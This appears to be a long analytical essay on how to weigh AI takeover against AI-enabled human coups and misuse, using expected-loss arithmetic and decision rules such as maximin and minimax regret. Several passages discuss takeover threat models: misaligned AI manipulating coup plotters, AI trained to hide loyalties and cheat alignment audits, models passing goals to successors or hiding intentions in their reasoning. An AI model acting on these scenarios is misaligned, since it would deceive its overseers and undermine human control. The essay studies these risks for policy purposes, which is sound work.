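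Even a reliable average might be the wrong number to use for some decisions. As one commenter pointed out, a little more alignment work makes a difference mainly in worlds where developers nearly succeed at alignment. The AI systems that take over in those worlds probably have some human values, so preventing those takeovers does less good than preventing an average one.

### How moral views change the answer

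Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone knew exactly what each ruler would do, but some of it is about predictions, such as whether humans would go extinct. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people now alive would die, with a 25% chance that everyone would. The greatest danger is that the AI expands industry until the Earth is uninhabitable. Keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a slight wish to do so could be enough. Redwood Research thinks such a wish is about 85% likely, while one reader put the likelihood at no more than 10–15%.

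Someone who cares only about people alive today would therefore worry much more about AI takeover. If a dictator killed 5% of them (an invented figure), s would be only 0.1. But Redwood Research stresses that people could survive an AI takeover and still lose control of nearly everything. To someone who cares mostly about what happens over billions of years, extinction may add little to that loss. Some people don't mind human extinction as such, a view that Andrew Critch calls "successionism". Davidson points out that a human who seized power might keep it.

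The risk of extreme suffering under a human ruler, by contrast, raises s. Suppose Herd is mostly right and a human ruler would score 0.8, against 0.2 for an AI. Then s is only 0.25. But Herd also accepts a 1–10% risk of a truly horrible person gaining control. If human rule has a 5% chance of leading to a future so full of suffering that we score it at −10, the human average falls to 0.26 and s rises to 0.93, well past the break-even value. People who think suffering matters much more than lost happiness would score that future even lower. AI takeover may carry the same danger, however, since an AI might torture people to carry out a threat. A 1% chance of the same future under AI would bring s down to 0.82.

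The welfare of AI systems could change the answer in either direction. If AI systems can have good lives, a civilization of them might be worth a great deal even with no humans in it, so AI takeover looks less bad. A human ruler might also exploit conscious AI workers indefinitely, and one mistake a decent ruler could make, according to Herd, is failing to recognize that AI systems matter morally. But if AI systems have no experiences, a universe run by them could contain nothing that matters. An AI that took over might also treat other AI systems badly.

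Sharing power among many value systems may be good in itself, or at least useful. People with different values can trade so that each gets what they care about most, and they can criticize one another's mistakes. A larger group is also more likely to include somebody with rare and valuable moral insight. If one person in 10,000 would use distant galaxies very well while most others would ignore them, a random group of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including such a person, compared with 0.01% for a lone ruler.

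Sharing power also carries risks, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would destroy everything and nobody could stop them. The risk would then be about 1% with 10,000 rulers and 63% with a million, and the best size for the group would be somewhere in between. A clique of conspirators would be much less diverse than a random sample of the same size, so ten plotters from one company might be little better than one. Cousin_it expects that if several rulers compete, the winners will be those who spend the least on ordinary people. Herd thinks a small group that cooperates would be safer than one person, because its members' worst wishes would tend to cancel out.

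A takeover by a dictator or by a single AI would impose one set of values on everyone. The loss of diversity is therefore more a reason to consider both outcomes severe than a way to tell which is worse. For the single national project, the same concern is a reason to prefer a council whose members really disagree and can block one another, instead of one that a president or a company has filled with allies.

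## How the three risks depend on one another

The calculation for the single national project used one probability each for AI takeover, misuse and human takeover. Forecasters usually estimate such probabilities one risk at a time, and the results can't simply be added. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of AI takeover at 40% and another puts the chance of human takeover at 30%. If the two can't both happen, the chance of some takeover is 70%. If they are independent, it is 58%, because there is a 12% chance that both happen. If every dictator eventually loses control to the AI systems that brought him to power, it is 40%.

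The same difficulty arises when a measure removes one of the risks. Epidemiologists call this the problem of competing risks. A patient who survives a heart attack may live long enough to die of cancer, so better heart treatment can raise the number of cancer deaths. Similarly, a country that prevents a coup still faces any other risks that the coup would have cut short.

One bad outcome may prevent another, as when a dictator with obedient AI stops everyone else from building the system that would have seized power. One may also make another more likely, as when a biological attack frightens a country into giving its president unlimited authority. Two outcomes may also share a cause. Companies that race each other tend to skimp on both alignment and checks against their own executives, so the risks of AI takeover and of a coup tend to rise together, even if neither leads to the other.

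### When one takeover displaces another

Suppose something adds one percentage point to the chance of human takeover. All the probabilities have to sum to 100%, so that point must come from somewhere. Part of it comes from futures in which AI would have taken over, and the rest from futures in which nobody would have. Leaving misuse aside,

change in expected loss = added chance of human takeover × (s − share drawn from AI takeover)

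Each additional human takeover adds s to the loss, and each AI takeover avoided subtracts 1. Moving probability to human takeover therefore lowers expected loss only if more than a fraction s of that probability comes from AI takeover. Likewise, preventing human takeovers raises expected loss when more than a fraction s of them would become AI takeovers instead.

If human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, so that s = 0.1, the answer depends on the share:

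| | Share of 0.2 | Share of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | +1 point | +1 point |
| AI takeover | −0.2 points | −0.05 points |
| No takeover | −0.8 points | −0.95 points |
| Change in expected loss | −0.0010 | +0.0005 |

People who agree on how bad each outcome is can still draw opposite conclusions if they disagree about how often a coup would prevent an AI takeover. This disagreement matters mainly to people who consider human takeover fairly mild. If human takeover is 0.7 times as bad as AI takeover (s = 0.7), preventing coups does more harm than good only if more than two thirds of them would have prevented an AI takeover. In Forethought's essay on human takeover, Tom Davidson leans toward believing that s is 1 or more, in which case preventing coups would not do more harm than good even if every coup would have done so.

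The condition also explains the single project's break-even value of 0.7. The project adds three points to human takeover and takes two from AI takeover (severity 1) and one from misuse (severity 0.1). The average severity of what it displaces is therefore (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 3, or 0.7. The share drawn from AI takeover is high because the project directly reduces the risk of misalignment by reducing racing, which it can do without a dictator. A coup without such a project has no comparable benefit, and the share it would draw from AI takeover is hard to guess.

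### The argument over preventing coups

People argued about that share in 2025 on the forum LessWrong, under Davidson's post announcing the study *AI-Enabled Coups*. One commenter objected to the claim that work on coups is valuable even if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. The commenter argued that a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen if it ends the race that makes AI dangerous, and that anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10% should then welcome a higher chance of human takeover.

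That threshold depends on the commenter's stated assumption that human takeover takes its probability from all the other futures in proportion to how likely they are. The share taken from AI takeover then equals the chance of AI takeover in futures without a coup. In the invented example for the single project, AI takeover has a 10% chance and human takeover 5%, so the share is 10/95, or about 0.105. At s = 0.1, preventing coups would do very slight harm.

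Finnveden, one of the study's three authors, agreed that a successful coup would leave much less risk of AI takeover, but he rejected the even draw, arguing that such a coup would mostly displace futures in which nobody would have taken over. Plotters who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and they can't ask many people to monitor it, because most people would oppose the plot. A misaligned AI would then have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. If the AI hands power to the plotters instead, alignment was probably going well and AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

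An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose companies race in half of all possible futures, AI takes over in 20% of the futures with a race and none of the others, and coups also happen only where companies race. AI takeover then has a 10% chance overall, but a coup that permanently prevents it displaces one 20% of the time. Now suppose alignment fails in 20% of futures, and AI takes over in half of those and none of the others, which again makes 10% overall. If nine out of ten successful coups happen where alignment has worked, and the tenth displaces an AI takeover half the time, then coups displace one only 5% of the time. At s = 0.1, preventing coups does harm in the first case and good in the second. Since the chance of AI takeover is the same in both, a better estimate of it wouldn't settle the disagreement.

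Another participant doubted that a coup would leave so little risk. The race between countries might go on. A misaligned AI might also take over the United States through human plotters and keep using them until it no longer needed them. And if someone can overthrow the American government with AI, people have neglected precautions that almost everybody wants, such as auditing models and protecting them from tampering, so they have probably neglected alignment too. Finnveden replied that AI powerful enough for a coup would also let a country with a big lead soon end the international race. He conceded that this argument fails if the race is very close.

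The point about neglected precautions is good, but the original objection still fails. Suppose that 20 of 100 futures with a successful coup would have ended in AI takeover without the coup, and that 15 still do. The other 85 end in lasting human rule, but only five of those human takeovers replaced an AI takeover, a share of about 0.06. Finnveden gets a low share because AI takeover was never likely in those futures, while his critic's reasons imply a low share because the coup does little to prevent AI takeover. The share is high only if AI takeover was likely before the coup and becomes unlikely after it.

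That could happen if the AI that carries out the coup is obedient, the next generation would not have been, and the new ruler halts development before that generation is built. Finnveden's inference is weakest in this case, because one generation's obedience is imperfect evidence about the next. But the ruler would also have to recognize the danger and stop, despite having won power by trusting AI.

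Finnveden also pointed out that the result isn't always easy to classify. A leader might believe he is in charge while AI systems that are bound to end up in control use him as a front. Since a takeover means lasting control, such a coup counts as an AI takeover, even if a human seems to be leading it at first.

Davidson's reply focused on attempted coups. Plotters might train an AI to hide its loyalties and cheat on alignment audits, put one company's systems throughout the army, or carry out an AI adviser's plan without fully understanding it. Each of these would also help a misaligned AI, which could offer ambitious people more power and gain influence by playing them against each other, much as Davidson believes the conquistadors did. The possibility of human takeover also intensifies the AI race, because the winner could gain personal control and the losers could end up under the winner's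 rule.

This matters because measures against coups mostly prevent attempts, and not every attempt succeeds. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 20% without an attempt. Half of all attempts succeed and rule out AI takeover, and failed attempts leave the chance at 20%. If human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover (s = 0.1), an attempt has an expected loss of 0.15, with 0.05 from human takeover and 0.10 from AI takeover. The expected loss without an attempt is 0.20, so preventing attempts looks harmful. But if the plotters' shortcuts turn another 5% of attempts into AI takeovers, the expected loss from an attempt also rises to 0.20 and the advantage disappears. That is a small increase to expect when people are deliberately teaching a powerful system to deceive its auditors. Davidson's argument is therefore probably enough to answer the objection in most cases, though nobody has measured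 any of these numbers.

Displacement still weakens the case for work on coups. With s = 0.1 and a share of 0.05, preventing a human takeover saves 0.05 instead of 0.1, so the advantage from neglectedness falls from threefold to one and a half times. The estimated value of work on AI takeover needs almost no correction. Even if a fifth of the AI takeovers it prevented became human takeovers, preventing one would still save 0.98 on average.

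Finnveden and Davidson both concluded that one has to judge each measure separately. Davidson expects audits, protection against tampering, and clear rules for AI in government and the military to reduce both misalignment and the risk of human takeover. He is less sure about requiring companies to disclose their AI's capabilities, because someone who trusts one company to win the race and solve alignment may see disclosure as an obstacle. He guesses that a centralized project would reduce misalignment but make human takeover more likely, so people who worry about either risk should be careful about the position they take on it. Another commenter worried that politicians who heard warnings about coups might install their own allies to supervise AI companies, or speed up the race with China.

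### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma in which alignment research could replace AI takeovers with human ones. Whoever controlled an aligned AGI would have more power than any existing technology can give, and probably no human can be trusted with it. A would-be dictator needs AI that reliably carries out long plans, and a misaligned system won't do that.

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the danger follows from the meaning of "alignment", because a completely aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because whom an AI is aligned with can vary. If its goals reflected the interests of every being that matters morally, there would be nobody whose interests it would disregard.

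Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a dictator's plans. In the worst case, partial alignment could let someone cause an enormous disaster while hardly reducing the danger of AI takeover. The risks depend heavily on whether the system keeps the goals its makers had when they trained it or adopts new ones when they change their minds. Adopting every change makes it more useful to a plotter, but a system with fixed goals can become misaligned when what people want changes. Some misaligned systems may be less dangerous than others, such as those whose goals are limited in time and scope, because such goals give less reason to gather enormous power.

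For these reasons the two philosophers call the relation a tradeoff that depends on context, not a strict dilemma. How severe the tradeoff is depends on the technique, who can use it, and what else restrains those people. The philosophers examined several techniques with these factors in mind.

Most developers train models by rewarding answers that people, or another AI applying written principles, rate as better. The usual aim is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a terrorist, and harmlessness is supposed to offset this. But a small amount of further training can remove the harmlessness, and users keep finding prompts that get around it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced the method based on written principles, acknowledges that the method also makes harmful systems easier to train.

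Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity while it runs, for example to make the model more honest or less inclined to seek power. The same technique can also make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power. It requires access to the model's internals, so for now only developers can use it on a closed model, but anyone can use it once the weights are public.

Corrigibility, a common goal in AI safety, means that people can correct an AI system after they have built it. Those people can also give it a new purpose, such as helping with a coup. An AI with firm goals of its own could refuse, and a superhuman one would usually succeed in resisting, but only if its developers had managed to make resisting such uses one of its goals. Making AI less able to act on its own also lowers the risk of misalignment but removes a possible source of resistance to misuse.

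Robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behavior stable under strange or hostile inputs, ranks best. It could stop users from tricking a model, and it would not contribute as directly to a misuse catastrophe. But a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to fix.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, to the extent that the techniques work. They ran no experiments and call the question speculative. They also count seizures of power as misuse, though these need different remedies. Better safeguards on public models help against users who trick a model into assisting with a pathogen, but do little against developers who can switch those safeguards off.

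Alignment research can involve a real tradeoff without doing net harm. If it only turned AI takeovers into human ones, it would lower expected loss at any s below 1. To do net harm, it would have to add human takeovers in futures that would otherwise have been safe, for instance because nobody would have put an unreliable system in charge of an army. At s = 0.5, it would have to add more than two human takeovers for every AI takeover it prevented. At s = 1, it would only have to add more than one, so the dilemma is most serious for people who think rule by a few would be as bad as rule by AI.

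Work on one kind of alignment can also undermine another, because people use the word for different aims. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three: AI that reliably does the task it is given, AI that doesn't worsen harmful social trends, and AI that doesn't try to take over. Someone worried about misinformation wants models to invent fewer facts, but someone worried about takeover may object that a better-informed model also understands its own situation better, and so could deceive its overseers more effectively. Similarly, training a model to keep objectionable content out of its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions.

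Jha and colleagues accept that some work serves several aims, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. But they reject the view that the aims rarely conflict in practice, because they have found no argument for it in the literature. Their own argument is also conceptual, and it shows that conflicts can happen but not how often or how badly. They suggest measuring how much reducing a model's invented facts improves the abilities it would need for scheming. Until someone measures this, there is no good basis for slowing work on accuracy.

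### Racing and weak security as shared causes

Where risks share a cause, reducing that cause avoids displacement. In the example where AI takeover and coups both happen only if companies race, preventing coups alone leaves the same futures exposed to AI takeover. If the chance of a race instead falls from 50% to 25%, the chance of AI takeover falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance of human takeover, if it started at 5%, falls to 2.5%. This lowers expected loss for any value of s.

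Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call measures of this kind "uniform improvements". Besides less racing, they suggest outside risk assessments before companies release a model, clearer liability for harm, and rules requiring AI providers to know who their customers are. They think social measures seldom trade one risk for another and therefore deserve more weight than narrow technical work. They recognize the release of model weights as an exception.

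The single national project is another important exception, because it acts on racing, a shared cause. It may reduce racing, but it does so by removing the competitors who could have checked its power. A treaty that slowed several separate companies would reduce racing and keep those competitors, if governments could enforce it. Racing is a reason to want coordination, but showing that coordination requires a merger takes a further argument.

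Better security reduces all three risks, provided that the people guarding a model's weights don't become the only ones who can inspect the model. Anyone who steals the weights can do nearly everything the model's designers can, including retraining it for their own purposes. An insider who can tamper with training could plant a secret loyalty, and a misaligned model could exploit the same weaknesses to pass its goals on to its successors. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have all had severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

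Shared causes also complicate forecasting. If a race to develop AI drives all three risks, the bad outcomes tend to occur together, and a measure that works well in calm conditions may do little when people need it most. For example, a council that supervises companies effectively in normal times might give in to pressure once a rival country pulls ahead.

### Misuse as a trigger for emergency rule

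A misuse catastrophe could lead to a human takeover. After an engineered epidemic or an attack on the power grid, a government might restrict movement, take over AI companies and postpone elections, and many frightened citizens would agree. Officials could keep those powers after the danger had passed. They might not need a real catastrophe, since they could exaggerate a small attack or blame an accident on terrorists.

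This makes misuse worse than its direct damage suggests. Suppose a misuse catastrophe has a severity of 0.1, and one in ten leads to a human takeover with a severity of 0.5. The average severity is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. For the single project, the one-point cut in misuse would be worth 0.0014 instead of 0.001, which barely changes the result. If half of these catastrophes led to lasting dictatorship, the average would be 0.3, and preventing misuse would become one of the better ways to prevent dictatorship.

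To avoid counting the same disaster twice, an analyst can classify each possible future by its lasting result. An attack that leads to permanent dictatorship then counts as human takeover, and a measure that prevents the attack also gets credit for preventing the dictatorship. An estimate of the measure's effect on human takeover would have to include both the takeovers it prevents by stopping attacks and those it makes easier.

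A limited attack might lead lawmakers to demand better security and outside audits instead of moving the country toward dictatorship. Those measures would also help against misalignment. The outcome depends heavily on what the law already allows in an emergency, because a government without a plan will probably improvise one that favors whoever is in office. Restricting AI to a few vetted organizations makes such an attack less likely, but a government that does seize emergency powers would then face fewer rivals.

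### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without any attack or coup. In gradual disempowerment, competition leads people to hand AI one decision after another, until companies and governments no longer respond to what humans want. A firm that keeps human managers loses to one that doesn't, and a government that stops needing workers and soldiers has less reason to listen to them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast this with another slow path to disaster, in which AI repeatedly disrupts society and weakens it until it collapses.

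Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. It can happen without misalignment in the usual sense, since each AI system may do what its operator asks, and it doesn't require anyone to intend harm or a small group to end up in charge. If the owners of a few AI companies end up in control, the result is power concentration. If AI systems come to pursue goals that nobody intended and can no longer be stopped, the result is AI takeover. But if people lose power to many obedient systems that serve competing organizations, the outcome should be listed separately.

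Losing control to AI in ordinary offices and companies also makes the other outcomes more likely. A population that no longer supplies labor or soldiers has little means of resisting a coup, and institutions that depend on AI for nearly everything are less likely to notice that one of their systems is misaligned. An early loss of control could therefore matter even if people might otherwise have reversed it.

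Measures that work against a sudden takeover may not prevent a gradual loss of control. A law that blocks one dangerous model does not stop thousands of harmless-looking decisions to delegate to AI, and better alignment could speed the process up, because people hand over more to systems they trust. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that society has much more influence over a gradual loss of control than over a sudden one, since no single system is powerful enough at the start to override everyone. But using that influence requires solving a coordination problem, because no firm wants to be the only one that keeps slower human managers.

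Even people who agree that gradual disempowerment is the danger can want AI to behave in opposite ways. Jha and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot that contradicts its users' false beliefs may keep them from losing touch with reality. But if a few companies decide when their models should contradict millions of people, those companies gain influence over what the public believes.

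The single project would probably do little about this danger. It would reduce competition among the companies that build AI, but banks, hospitals and armies would still compete to use it. If so, the danger isn't a reason to prefer either the project or separate companies, but it still matters in deciding how quickly governments and firms should hand work over to AI.

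## Decision rules for disputed probabilities

Every calculation so far has needed a probability for each outcome, and people who study AI closely disagree about those probabilities. A government choosing between a single AI project and several companies can't wait for them to agree. It can use its best guess at the probabilities, or it can use a decision rule that doesn't need one for every outcome.

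Such rules are meant for deep uncertainty, as opposed to risk. A casino faces risk, because it knows every result a roulette wheel can give and how often each comes up. Under deep uncertainty, people have no good grounds for saying how likely each outcome is, and sometimes they can't even list all the outcomes. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat "ambiguity" and "Knightian uncertainty" as other names for deep uncertainty.

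*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a scale of uncertainty from problems ordinary statistics can handle to total ignorance, where people don't know what they don't know. The theft of model weights is fairly near the statistical end, because companies suffer break-ins often enough to count them. The chance that a superhuman AI will seek power is much closer to total ignorance, because nobody has ever observed a superhuman AI.

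Writing about climate change, the philosopher John Broome advises people to estimate the probabilities as best they can and then choose the option with the best expected result. Mogensen and Thorstad see a danger in this, because the best option under one estimate may be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't rule out.

### The rules applied to one example

Suppose a government has three options: a single national project, several separate developers, or several developers who all submit to the same outside audits. It considers two scenarios. In the first, alignment is hard, but whoever controls powerful AI accepts limits on their power. In the second, alignment is easy, but whoever controls powerful AI accepts no limits. The losses below are invented, on a scale where the loss from an AI takeover is 100, with regret in parentheses.

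| Option | Alignment hard, rulers restrained | Alignment easy, rulers unrestrained | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 20 (0) | 35 (27) | 35 | 27 |
| Several developers | 40 (20) | 8 (0) | 40 | 20 |
| Several developers, shared audits | 28 (8) | 12 (4) | 28 | 8 |

Under any decision rule, the first step is to drop each option that is dominated, meaning that some other option is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. An unsupervised single project with losses of 20 and 45 would be dropped because the supervised one is never worse. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus on this step but know of no uniquely correct way to choose among the remaining options.

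**Maximin** means choosing the option whose largest loss is smallest. (The name comes from payoffs, where the aim is to maximize the minimum.) Shared audits win with a largest loss of 28. Without audits, the single project would win, because 35 is less than 40.

A common objection, which Puppe and Schlag (2006) discuss, is that maximin concentrates on the worst state, however bad it is. Suppose the government adds a state in which alignment is almost impossible and the losses are 90 for the single project, 92 for several developers and 91 with audits. Maximin now favors the single project. Compared with audits, this choice saves one point if alignment is almost impossible and gives up 23 points if it is easy.

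Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, shows that maximin can also make evidence useless. A man suspects that his ladder is defective. If he buys a new one, he loses 1 whether or not the old one is sound. If he uses the old one, he loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Suppose he can test the ladder, and the test is right 95% of the time. If the ladder is defective and he follows the test result, his expected loss is 1.45, which is more than the 1 he loses by buying a new ladder whatever the result. Under maximin, he therefore replaces the ladder even if it passes. A government that followed maximin could ignore reassuring safety tests in the same way, however accurate they were, unless they were infallible.

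**Minimax regret** avoids both problems. Leonard Savage proposed it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald, because he thought maximin too pessimistic. An option's regret in a given state is its loss minus the smallest loss available in that state, and the chooser takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. If alignment is hard, the smallest loss is 20, and the regret is 20 for several developers and 8 for audits. If alignment is easy, the smallest loss is 8, and the regret is 27 for the single project and 4 for audits. Shared audits are again the choice, with a largest regret of 8.

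The nearly hopeless state doesn't affect this choice, because its regrets are only 0, 2 and 1. With the ladder, evidence matters because trusting the test cuts the largest expected regret from 2 to 0.45.

According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), theorists of policy choice now use minimax rules more than any other approach, usually with regret as the measure of loss. Climate researchers use them too. For example, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) found the best policy for each state of the world, calculated its regret in all the others, and picked the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

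But minimax regret ignores what people know about probabilities. Savage imagines an even-money bet, in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, one would toss a coin to choose a side, though nearly anyone would have bet against obsolescence. He found the rule acceptable mainly when the largest regret is small compared with what other serious options put at stake. Shared audits fit that description, since their largest regret is 8, compared with 20 and 27 for the other options. Savage later became less confident in such rules, and in the preface to the revised edition he lists them among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

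**Maxmin expected utility** lets the chooser use some information about probabilities without settling on a single number. Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced it in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). The chooser states a range of probabilities, such as "between 20% and 80%", which philosophers call an imprecise credence. The chooser then calculates each option's expected loss at every probability in the range and picks the option whose highest expected loss is lowest.

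| Chance that alignment is hard | Single project | Several developers | Shared audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 27.5 | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| 40% to 60% | 29.0 | 27.2 | 21.6 |
| 20% to 80% | 32.0 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| 0% to 100% | 35.0 | 40.0 | 28.0 |

The rule is the same as minimizing expected loss when the range is a single probability, and the same as maximin when it covers every probability. Audits do best in every row, but without them the choice would switch from several developers to the single project as the range widened, even if its midpoint stayed at 50%. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rule gives the most extreme probabilities too much weight, because an option can do much better than the alternatives at all the moderate ones and still be rejected.

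In this example the choice of rule hardly matters, because shared audits also have the lowest expected loss whenever the chance that alignment is hard is between about 25% and 74%. Even outside that range, choosing audits is a small mistake. Someone who puts the chance at 80% expects to lose 23 with the single project and 24.8 with audits, a difference of 1.8. If the right figure were 20%, the expected loss would be 16.8 higher with the single project than with audits.

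Without the audits, the rules conflict. Maximin favors the single project, minimax regret favors several developers, and expected loss favors the single project only if the chance that alignment is hard exceeds 57%. A government in that position might do better to look for another option than to argue about which rule is correct.

### When the members of a group disagree

Savage also adapted minimax regret to groups whose members disagree about the facts but share values, as jurors are supposed to. Each member uses their own probabilities to calculate the expected loss of every option. Their regret for an option is how much its expected loss exceeds that of the option they think best. The group chooses the option whose largest regret among the members is smallest.

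Suppose one adviser puts the chance that alignment is hard at 10% and another puts it at 90%. The first prefers several developers and expects losses to be 2.4 higher with audits. The second prefers the single project and expects losses to be 4.9 higher with audits. Each expects losses to be at least 15 higher with the other's favorite than with their own. Neither adviser would therefore consider audits a serious mistake, even though both prefer another option.

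Savage calls this group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because it makes no difference how many people hold an opinion. If 99 advisers said 10% and one said 90%, the result would be the same as with one adviser on each side. An adviser can also change the result by exaggerating. Suppose audits aren't available and the advisers say 20% and 90%. The rule then favors several developers, but if the more worried adviser claims to be certain that alignment is hard, it favors the single project.

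Savage considers lying less of a problem when one investigator applies the rule for a whole field, taking account of every opinion its members consider reasonable. But somebody then has to decide which opinions are reasonable, and much of the dispute about AI takeover is over that question.

### A rejected option can change the choice

The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out another flaw in minimax regret. When the only options are the single project and several developers, their largest regrets are 27 and 20, so the rule selects several developers. We can then add a complete halt to AI development, which loses 5 if alignment is hard but 50 if it is easy, perhaps because an unrestrained government enforces the halt.

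| Option | Regret if alignment is hard | Regret if alignment is easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 15 | 27 | 27 |
| Several developers | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Halt | 0 | 42 | 42 |

The rule now selects the single project. Adding the halt as an option reversed the decision, even though nobody chose the halt and the other two options didn't change. Savage compares this to a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have duck instead of chicken.

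This could matter in politics, because anyone who draws up the list of options could add one just to change the result. Including shared audits on the list offers some protection. Adding the halt raises their largest regret from 8 to 23, and they still win. But a halt that lost nothing if alignment was hard would raise it to 28, and the single project, whose largest regret is 27, would win.

Savage replies that minimax regret is a rule of thumb for people who can't say what "best" means because they don't know the probabilities, and that nobody claims it finds the best option. He also thinks the reversal is less strange in a group. A banquet committee that was about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose was available. This is a fair defense of using the rule to reach a compromise, but a poor defense of an official who presents the result as the safest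 policy. Analysts should at least rerun the comparison without each rejected option and report whether the choice changes.

### Robust decision-making

Two states are far too few for a real decision about AI. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a report for the research organization RAND, presents robust decision-making, a method that tests policies against a very large number of possible futures. Analysts look for a strategy that has small regret across a wide range of plausible futures, preferably on more than one view of what counts as a good result, without needing to forecast which future will happen.

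Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the steps with a 2000 study on whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-saving technology. Robalino and Lempert, who ran the study, built a computer model of people making decisions about energy and compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of both. They fixed the inputs that were well known and gave the others a plausible range. This left too many combinations to run, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that could represent the rest. They then identified the five inputs that mattered most, varied those, and measured each policy's regret in every resulting future.

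The combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and the new technology either became more efficient with scale or gave its users a chance to learn. The researchers brought in probabilities only after establishing this, to map how likely severe climate damage and these economic effects would have to be for each policy to perform best. The method's final step is to search the full set of combinations for futures in which the recommended policy fails, and to revise the policy or the set of futures if there are any.

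For the single AI project, analysts would first agree with officials on the options and what to measure, such as the chances of AI takeover, human takeover and a misuse catastrophe. Then they would build a model of how each option affects those chances. The model might include how much safety work developers skip when a rival is close, how often auditors catch a secret loyalty, and how readily a president overrules the supervising council. Each unknown would get a range, such as 0 to 24 months for America's lead over China, or 10% to 90% for the share of tampering that audits catch.

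A computer would run thousands of combinations and record every option's regret in each. Another program would then look for what the failures have in common. It might find that shared audits do badly mostly when they catch less than a third of tampering and the lead is under six months. The analysts could then revise the policy to give auditors direct access to training records, or to have the companies agree in advance to pool their computing power if the lead shrinks to six months. They would test the revised policy on the same combinations, look for new failures and repeat.

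The officials would have a short list of conditions under which each option fails. They would still have to judge how likely those conditions are, but this is easier than agreeing on the probability of AI takeover. Some of the conditions can also be tested, such as how much tampering auditors catch. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that such methods can help experts, officials and the public talk to each other again.

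A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that had put an AI policy through all these steps. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on LessWrong, recommends doing so, but its author knows of nobody who has. Related work includes *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), which uses generative AI to make large-scale policy assessments affordable, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which urges governments to prepare for a range of futures and to have outsiders stress-test the most influential forecasting models.

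The LessWrong proposal describes several difficulties. Policies that change when a warning sign appears depend on people seeing the sign in time, but governments and companies may keep the relevant facts secret until it is too late to prepare. If many think tanks adapt the same model, they may all make the same mistake. And AI companies could use a public model to predict what their critics will do.

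It is also hard to know whether the method works. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that its users can't yet observe the long-run results of their decisions, so the case for it has to rest mostly on argument. The lack of data would be worse for AI than for carbon taxes. Robalino and Lempert could draw on physics and on evidence about energy prices, whereas a model of AI-enabled coups would consist largely of its builders' opinions. Running the model 10,000 times would not turn those opinions into evidence, but it could show that a policy fails under nearly everybody's assumptions, or that a much-discussed dispute makes no difference to the choice.

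### Judgments hidden in the setup

A critic can object that these rules only move the disputed judgments into the choice of states, where they are harder to see. Suppose an analyst adds a state in which the auditors leak the companies' secrets to China, with losses of 20 for the single project, 25 for several developers and 50 with shared audits. The largest regret for audits rises to 30, and minimax regret now selects several developers. The rule gives this state as much influence as any other, even if the analyst thinks it very unlikely, while leaving it out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

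Dominitz and Manski accept that the chosen action can vary greatly with the list of states. Too short a list reflects what they call "incredible certitude", a strong belief without a credible basis, while too long a list throws away good information. They want the list to be realistic but admit that "realistic" is vague too. For empirical research, they advise starting with weak assumptions and strengthening them step by step, or starting with strong ones and weakening them, to see which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

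A rough probability can help here, even for someone who distrusts exact ones. If the two original states are equally likely, audits have the lowest expected loss as long as the chance of the leak is below about 14%. People can debate whether the chance is above or below that threshold without agreeing on anything else.

How analysts divide up the options can matter as much as how they divide up the states. The domain criterion, an older rule, picks the option that is best for the largest share of all possible probabilities. Under this rule, shared audits win with 49% of the range, against 26% for the single project and 25% for several developers. But if analysts replace shared audits with two almost identical versions, one losing 28.1 and 11.9 and the other 27.9 and 12.1, the two versions split that share and the single project wins with just under 26%.

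Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which two similar candidates divide the vote. They prefer a rule closer to approval voting, under which an option is acceptable at every probability where its expected loss is below a fixed limit. With a limit of 25, each version of the audits is acceptable across about 81% of the range, several developers across 53% and the single project across 33%.

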